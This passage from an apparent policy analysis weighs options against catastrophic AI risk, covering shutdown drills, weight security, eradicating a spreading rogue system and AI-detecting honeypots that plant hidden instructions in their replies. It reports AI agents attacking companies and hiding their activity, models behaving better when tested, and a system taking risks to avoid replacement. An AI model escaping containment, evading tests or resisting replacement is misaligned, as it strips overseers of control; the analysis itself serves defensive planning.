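Biological defences have the smallest worst-case regret, mostly because they work against two pathways. Choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret is now called the minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. It suits a government that would rather avoid a serious mistake than rely on one theory.

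The advisers can also work out how likely a scenario would have to be for them to choose a different option. Let q be the chance that theft is the main risk, and suppose the other two scenarios are equally likely. Weight security then averts 6 + 12q points on average and biological defences avert 11 + 2q, so weight security is better only if q is above 50 percent. Rehearsed shutdown comes first only if the chance that loss of control is the main risk exceeds about 53 percent. The advisers therefore only need to decide whether either of these risks is more likely than not to be the main one.

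Better information about costs could make even that unnecessary. Shutdown drills on a harmless model are probably much cheaper than securing a company against foreign intelligence services. If rehearsed shutdown cost a quarter as much as the other options, it would avert 20, 60 and 20 points for the same money, more than either of the others in all three scenarios. It makes sense to start by estimating costs, since they are much easier to find out than the probability of a rogue AI.

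### Building a portfolio

Willis and colleagues chose not to use probabilities as the main way to compare their six hazards, because doing so would have hidden more information than it revealed. They also thought expert surveys would probably be inadequate for risks as new as AI. Governments can buy more than one measure, and Willis and colleagues recommend a portfolio that planners test against many scenarios and can adjust over time. A good portfolio does acceptably well across those scenarios, even if another would do better in one of them.

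In the invented example, splitting the budget equally between the three options averts 12, 9.3 and 8.7 points and lowers the worst-case regret from 8 points to 6.3. These figures assume that a third of the money buys a third of the benefit, which isn't true of every measure. For example, a company that secures only a third of the routes to its model weights may gain almost nothing.

Measures also overlap. Biological defences can only reduce the theft losses that weight security doesn't prevent, so together they remove 1 − 0.70 × 0.85, or 40.5 percent, of those losses, instead of the 45 percent found by adding their effects. This changes the ranking if the government can afford two full options. When the effects are added, weight security and biological defences are the best pair, with a worst-case regret of 9 points. Accounting for the overlap raises their regret to 9.9 points, and weight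 security with rehearsed shutdown becomes slightly better, at 9.1, so the best pair doesn't always include the option that is safest to buy alone.

Willis and colleagues prefer measures that protect against several hazards, partly because such measures cost less overall and partly because they may help against a hazard nobody has listed. An asteroid deflection system, by contrast, has little other use.

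RAND has a more formal version of this approach called robust decision-making. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes it as a way to improve decisions rather than predictions. Analysts simulate a proposed strategy in many possible futures and look for what the failures have in common. They then change the strategy to deal with those failures and test it again.

RAND researchers used the method in the 2000s with a water agency east of Los Angeles. They found that the agency's plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: much less rain fell, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could act on this without knowing the probability of each future, by saving more water early and watching for signs of the three conditions before paying for anything more expensive.

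A plan for AI could have similar triggers. A government might buy more respirators if open-weight models began to catch up with closed ones, or invest more in containment if developers kept failing their shutdown drills. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, also wants analysts to use several competing models and involve the public. Lempert helped write the 2024 assessment, so his support for this approach isn't independent of the assessment's recommendation.

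The method is harder to apply to AI risk than to water planning. Engineers have tested models of rivers and reservoirs, whereas Willis and colleagues found little rigorous modelling of AI risk. Analysts could simulate a thousand AI futures, but they would have to invent most of the relationships in the model. The RAND team therefore also recommend games and exercises, which can reveal a missing phone number or legal power without an accurate model.

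People may also disagree about what counts as a good result. A shutdown that protects a rich country's banks might cut off a poorer country's hospitals. Giving each option a single score, such as the points in the example, would hide that conflict. Willis and colleagues want the affected communities to take part in such decisions and planners to consider who bears the consequences.

### Objections

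Regret depends on which scenarios the planners include, so one extreme scenario can decide the ranking, however unlikely it is. Suppose one adviser adds a scenario in which loss of control accounts for 80 points and the other two pathways for 10 each. In that scenario, rehearsed shutdown would avert 20 points, biological defences 3.5 and weight security 3. The worst-case regret of biological defences rises from 8 points to 16.5, while that of rehearsed shutdown stays at 13, so rehearsed shutdown moves into first place.

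This makes the method easy to manipulate. Planners can limit the manipulation by agreeing on the scenarios before anyone calculates a result, and by letting critics add their own. If the preferred option changes with each addition, the analysis hasn't settled the choice. Planners can then use the break-even calculation to find how likely a new scenario would have to be to change which option is preferred.

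Measures that serve every hazard could also take money away from prevention. They are easier to defend politically, since a generator will be useful in the next storm even if no AI system ever escapes. In a 2009 study of American elections, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. A government with the same incentives might buy plenty of generators and neglect the security of model weights, which would be a serious mistake if some AI catastrophes left no survivors.

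Analysts should also credit an AI budget only with what it adds. If a health ministry would have bought the respirators anyway, paying for them out of the AI budget reduces no risk. If the extra money doubles the stock, the benefit is real, whichever hazard officials used to justify the spending.

Some last-resort measures are dangerous even if nobody uses them. A country that prepared nuclear weapons to produce an electromagnetic pulse would alarm its rivals, even if it said they were meant for use against rogue AI. A program built to break into computers and delete an AI system could escape or be stolen. Even a switch that lets one person halt all of a developer's models would be an attractive target for hackers.

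The tables above leave this out because no option in them does any harm. Suppose the government considers an AI tool that hunts down rogue systems, which costs the same as the other options and removes 40 percent of the losses from loss of control. It would avert 8, 24 and 8 points in the three original scenarios, and its worst-case regret would be 10 points, the smallest of the four options. But if keeping the tool ready created 10 points of new expected loss, the losses averted would fall to −2, 14 and −2, and its worst-case regret would rise to 20 points, the largest of the four.

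Nobody knows whether the true figure is 10 points or 1. Planners should therefore estimate the danger of having a last-resort measure separately from the danger of using it, before they build anything. Studying such a tool on paper is much safer than keeping one ready, but planners then can't be sure that it would work.

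## Where does AI lack an option that other hazards have, and why?

A fair comparison has to rate the options for every hazard on the same scale of readiness. An AI tool for hunting rogue systems has been proposed but not built, whereas countries already have respirators in warehouses and shelters under apartment blocks. But developers have halted AI training runs in practice, while missile defences against a nuclear attack have worked only in planned tests.

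### The measures side by side

The table rates the strongest technical or logistical measures for each aim. "Used in practice" means people operate or maintain the measure, even if the catastrophe has never happened. "Tested but not ready" means it has worked in trials but nobody could rely on it in a real event. "Proposed only" means nobody has tested it realistically, and "absent" means nobody has a workable proposal. Some cells have two marks because the rating depends on the case.

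| Mitigation aim | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemics | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the likelihood of an event | Used in practice: halts to training, weight security, staged release | Used in practice: coded locks on weapons | Used in practice: DNA screening | Used in practice: emission cuts |
| Disrupt the mechanism that leads to harm | Used in practice on a developer's own machines: shutdown. Proposed only for a system that has spread worldwide: AI hunting tools | Tested but not ready: missile defence | Used in practice: respirators, ventilation | Used in practice: new forests. Proposed only: reflecting sunlight |
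| Reduce the severity of effects | Used in practice: software patches, isolated backups, manual controls | Used in practice: fallout shelters | Used in practice: vaccines, drugs | Used in practice: cyclone shelters, sea walls |
| Improve response and recovery | Used in practice after sudden failures: restarting grids, rebuilding computers. Absent for gradual loss of control | Used in practice for the first months: food and medical stocks | Used in practice: emergency vaccine deliveries | Used in practice: disaster relief, insurance |

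The first AI mark is based mainly on the events of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic halted training and OpenAI gave a small group of testers early access to its most dangerous cyber abilities. OpenAI also shut down the agents that had attacked Hugging Face, though its staff took hours to begin the shutdown and days to find every copy. If copies were running on other people's machines around the world, responders could close some accounts and isolate some networks. They would need the last-resort options that Vermeer examined to stop the rest, and nobody has tried those options against an AI system.

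Most of the measures for severity and recovery come from ordinary cybersecurity and disaster planning and were not designed for AI. The AI column includes them because they reduce the harm from an AI-assisted attack. If the table were limited to AI-specific measures, those two cells would contain little besides the patching that Anthropic's partners have done ahead of attackers.

AI has five large gaps, though it looks only slightly worse than nuclear war on this scale. The marks don't show how much of a hazard each measure covers.

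### Nobody can recall copied weights

People can sometimes recover dangerous materials. In 1994 the United States bought about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan and moved it to Tennessee. After smallpox was eradicated, laboratories destroyed their samples of the virus or sent them to two official stores, in the United States and Russia. That recall missed at least six vials, which a government scientist found in a storeroom near Washington in 2014.

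Model weights are harder to recover, because copying them costs almost nothing and nobody can know who holds a copy. Pandemic planners have a similar problem with genetic sequences. The full sequence of the 1918 influenza virus has been public since 2005, and nobody can withdraw it. But turning a sequence into a virus takes laboratory skill and materials that suppliers can refuse to sell, whereas running a copied model takes only a computer.

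Money and research cannot bring back weights that are already public, but research could make future releases safer. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the data they used to train models. The models remained poor at the subject even after 10,000 steps of further training on such text, but they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in a prompt.

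Defenders can also make recall less important by protecting what a model might attack. The Effective Altruism Forum post *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that if people could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm, even open-weight models would no longer be an existential risk. Nobody has shown that defences can become that strong.

### Nobody can reliably remove a system that has spread

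People have eradicated only two infectious diseases, smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest. Smallpox was a favourable case because it infected only humans, most patients had an obvious rash, and one vaccination protected people for years. Health workers could therefore find each outbreak and vaccinate everyone around it. A capable AI system would be harder to eradicate because it could hide its copies, and no single patch protects every kind of computer.

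Incomplete removal achieves little against something that copies itself. If responders delete all but a fraction r of the copies, and the remaining copies double every d hours, the system returns to its former size after

t = d × log₂(1/r)

If the number of copies doubled every 12 hours, deleting 99 percent of them would set the system back by about 3.3 days, and deleting 99.9 percent by about 5 days. If the number doubled every three days, deleting 99 percent would set it back by about 20 days, which might be long enough to repair the flaw that let the system spread.

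This gap exists mainly because the adversary may adapt. For example, Vermeer warns that a rogue AI might discover the kill switch in people's own "digital vermin" and use it first.

Vermeer thinks that shutting down the internet physically to contain an AI is probably infeasible unless engineers first rebuild much of the network's infrastructure to allow a quick disconnection. Governments could in principle fund that work. Removing every copy of the AI, however, is a research problem that may have no solution.

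### There is no agreed alarm

A country would struggle to hide a sizeable nuclear test because more than 300 monitoring stations around the world measure vibrations, sounds and radioactive particles. This network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. For AI, most early warning signs are in private companies' logs, so outsiders depend on what the companies notice and report, either voluntarily or because they are required to.

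Companies have weak incentives to raise the alarm early. Willis and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a company can profit from a complicated model without being responsible for the quality of its individual predictions. Her example is a prisoner who serves an excessive sentence because of a mistake in a risk score. Similarly, a developer that raises an alarm about AI bears much of the harm if the alarm is false, while other people get most of the benefit if it is true.

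Outsiders can build some sensors. Reworr and Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research set up a honeypot, a decoy server that attracts hackers. Its replies contained hidden instructions that a language model might follow but a person or simple program would not. It also measured how quickly the attacker responded. In about three months it recorded more than 8 million attempted attacks, of which eight appeared to come from AI agents. A larger network of decoys could give an early sign that an AI system was spreading, although a careful system might learn to avoid them.

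More money would pay for more decoys, and research could make them better at recognising AI, but neither would settle who has to raise the alarm, at what threshold, and what happens next. Companies and governments have to agree on this in advance because an AI system can act faster than officials can negotiate. Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection and verification, which he acknowledges is one of its most obvious limitations.

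### There is no stockpile or standing response force

Since the 1970s, the United States has kept scientists and technicians from its weapons laboratories on call for nuclear emergencies, such as a terrorist threat to set off a bomb. Many countries have teams that respond to ordinary cyberattacks, but no government seems to have announced a team trained and equipped to respond to a rogue AI.

The work could be enormous. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. At 15 minutes each, repairing them all would have taken about 2.1 million hours, or three weeks for 10,000 technicians working ten hours a day. But most of the computers were running again within about a week, because thousands of organisations used their own staff. A national team would therefore be most useful for working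 out what such staff should do and telling them quickly.

A stockpile for AI emergencies would include spare transformers and network equipment, clean computers, and pre-checked installation disks. It should also include AI models that investigators can run on their own machines, since commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack in July 2026.

Money could close most of this gap quite fast. After a worm disrupted thousands of computers in November 1988, the Pentagon's research agency set up a response centre at Carnegie Mellon University within weeks. But no organisation is responsible for AI emergencies. Gruetzemacher wants experts to list the conditions under which people could still regain control of a rogue AI, and engineers to secure those conditions, but he is unsure which organisation could manage such a project.

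### There is no recovery plan for gradual loss of control

Climate change is also gradual, but scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958. Governments can see how much the level has risen and estimate how much warming another tonne of emissions will cause. Nobody has a comparable measurement of how much control people still have over their institutions.

The underlying difficulty is that the way AI would cause harm is unknown. Willis and colleagues point out that even if people lost control of a very capable AI system, it is unclear how a catastrophe would follow. If they lost control gradually, it would also be unclear when they had lost it. A bank that lets an AI system approve loans can still overrule it, but that power is of little use if no one at the bank still knows how to assess a loan.

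Researchers could start by measuring reliance on AI. An organisation could record how often its staff overrule an AI system, how often they are right to do so, and how long the organisation can work without it. These figures would show a trend but not the point at which it becomes irreversible. Gruetzemacher suggests judging a recovery partly by whether people keep the ability to change course later. Planners could apply the same standard before anything has gone wrong, for example by asking whether a hospital could return to its older methods within a month.

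Research has to come first, because a government can't fund a recovery without knowing what it wants to restore. Money would help later, for instance by paying staff to keep the older methods in use.

### In what ways is AI easier to control?

Roughly a dozen companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the most capable models, whereas greenhouse gases come from billions of vehicles, boilers and fields. The chip supply is even more concentrated, since the chipmaker TSMC relies on machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can build. Governments can therefore influence the whole industry through a few firms. This advantage is temporary for any particular ability, because open-weight models tend to catch up with the best closed ones within months. Restricting the supply of new chips also doesn't stop existing ones from working.

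AI systems depend on equipment that people run. According to Gruetzemacher, an advanced system would need data centres, networks, robots, factories and power to operate worldwide. Cutting off any one would limit the system, although it might survive in one region with fewer of them.

Developers can also copy a model and test the copy, which no one can do with a country or the climate. If a shutdown method passed 3,000 automated tests in a row, the developer could be 95 percent confident that its failure rate in similar conditions was below 0.1 percent. Vaccine researchers need thousands of volunteers and several months to gather evidence on that scale. But the tests provide little evidence about situations that nobody thought to simulate, and a model may behave better than usual if it detects that it is being tested.

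AI developers can also pause their work. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days without losing what the models had already learned. By contrast, a virus keeps spreading while researchers develop a vaccine, and stopping all greenhouse gas emissions for 11 days would cut off much of the world's power and transport.

Gruetzemacher also suggests that people might be able to deter an AI system, unlike an influenza virus, because a system able to plan might not attempt a takeover if it expected to be contained. This is speculative, and he points out that a system that expected its developer to replace it soon might take large risks anyway.

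A developer loses most of these advantages when someone else obtains the weights. The outsider doesn't have to pause when the developer does, and can run the model on a few chips that nobody is tracking. Nuclear planners, by contrast, can do little to stop a leader from ordering an attack, but they know how to protect people from fallout. Because a developer can do so little once the weights are out, there is good reason to spend much of an AI budget on security and testing before release.

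### Would the other measures work at full scale?

It is largely fair to criticise the table for making the other hazards look easier to mitigate than they are, because their measures might also fail in the worst case. The 2024 assessment included asteroid deflection among its options, although Willis and colleagues note that NASA had tested only one approach. In that test, in 2022, a spacecraft hit an asteroid about 150 metres wide and changed its orbit around a larger one. The asteroids that could devastate the whole world are about 3 kilometres wide and, at the same density, would have about 8,000 times the mass.

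The hazards in the table have similar problems. Missile defence would be rated only "proposed only" against a thousand warheads. Food stocks would run out within months, and nobody knows how well today's sea walls and crops would cope with more than 4°C of warming. Vaccines help only if people accept them, and Willis and colleagues point to recent mistrust as a reason for governments to rebuild public confidence. Gruetzemacher is sceptical that governments' resilience plans would work in a nationwide crisis, partly because plans to keep the government itself running have weaknesses. The RAND team includes such plans among its options for nuclear war.

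However, partial success helps more against most of these hazards than it does against AI. Shelters for a tenth of the population protect that tenth, and a sea wall protects one city even if the next has none. Deleting nine-tenths of the copies of a spreading AI system delays it only by the time the remaining copies take to double three or four times. A virus can also recover from a partial response, but vaccinated people usually keep some protection while it spreads. The criticism is a good reason to lower several marks for the other hazards, but AI is still the harder problem once a system has spread.

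### Do untested ideas count as options?

The table may also overstate the options for mitigating AI risk. It lists hunter/killer AI, which is only an idea, beside vaccines, and this may make officials overconfident. A government that believed it could hunt down an escaped system might allow riskier training. Emergency planners should therefore treat anything marked "proposed only" as unavailable.

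Even calling AI shutdown "used in practice" may be an overstatement. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. If so, nobody has used shutdown on the kind of system for which planners most need it, and nobody can measure how well today's methods would work on a much more capable model. Fallout shelters are also untested in a nuclear war, but physicists can measure how much radiation a wall stops.

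Yet Willis and colleagues applied a looser standard to supervolcanoes than to AI in their 2024 assessment. They listed "theoretical, untested" options for reducing a supervolcano's effects, including tents in the stratosphere and "sky bots", drones that would fly into an eruption and suck up ash and sulphur dioxide. They left the same cell empty for AI, although hunter/killer AI would qualify under the standard that admitted sky bots. A stricter standard would exclude both but still leave AI with the measures that people have used.

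### How much of the 2024 finding still stands?

It would be more accurate to say that developers have usable options while they control an AI system, but no one has a reliable option after a capable system has spread. The original claim that AI had no technical or logistical options was probably too broad even in 2024, when companies already used isolated backups and software patches. It is weaker now that developers have halted training and shut down misbehaving agents.

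The argument that the pathways are undefined is also weaker. Chin has mapped several of them, Smith and colleagues have rehearsed a response to rogue AI agents, and Axios mentions a later RAND report with nine mitigation strategies. This work makes planning easier but doesn't show which pathway is likely, so the deep uncertainty remains.

Willis and colleagues described fears of a supercapable AI as thought exercises rather than "empirical and evidence-based concerns". That description is now out of date, since AI agents have broken into real companies and hidden some of their activity. Their judgement that the evidence didn't point to a takeover within 30 years is harder to assess, because the incidents of 2026 show that agents can act against their developers' wishes, but not that they could overpower a society.

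The finding is strongest for what happens after containment fails. A year later, Vermeer, at the same institute, was similarly pessimistic about a rogue AI that had spread worldwide, and concluded that it was imperative to prevent such a crisis. Nobody has demonstrated a better tool since. The RAND assessment left governments with policy and research instead, but policy may not be enough, given the doubts of the experts Romanosky and colleagues consulted.
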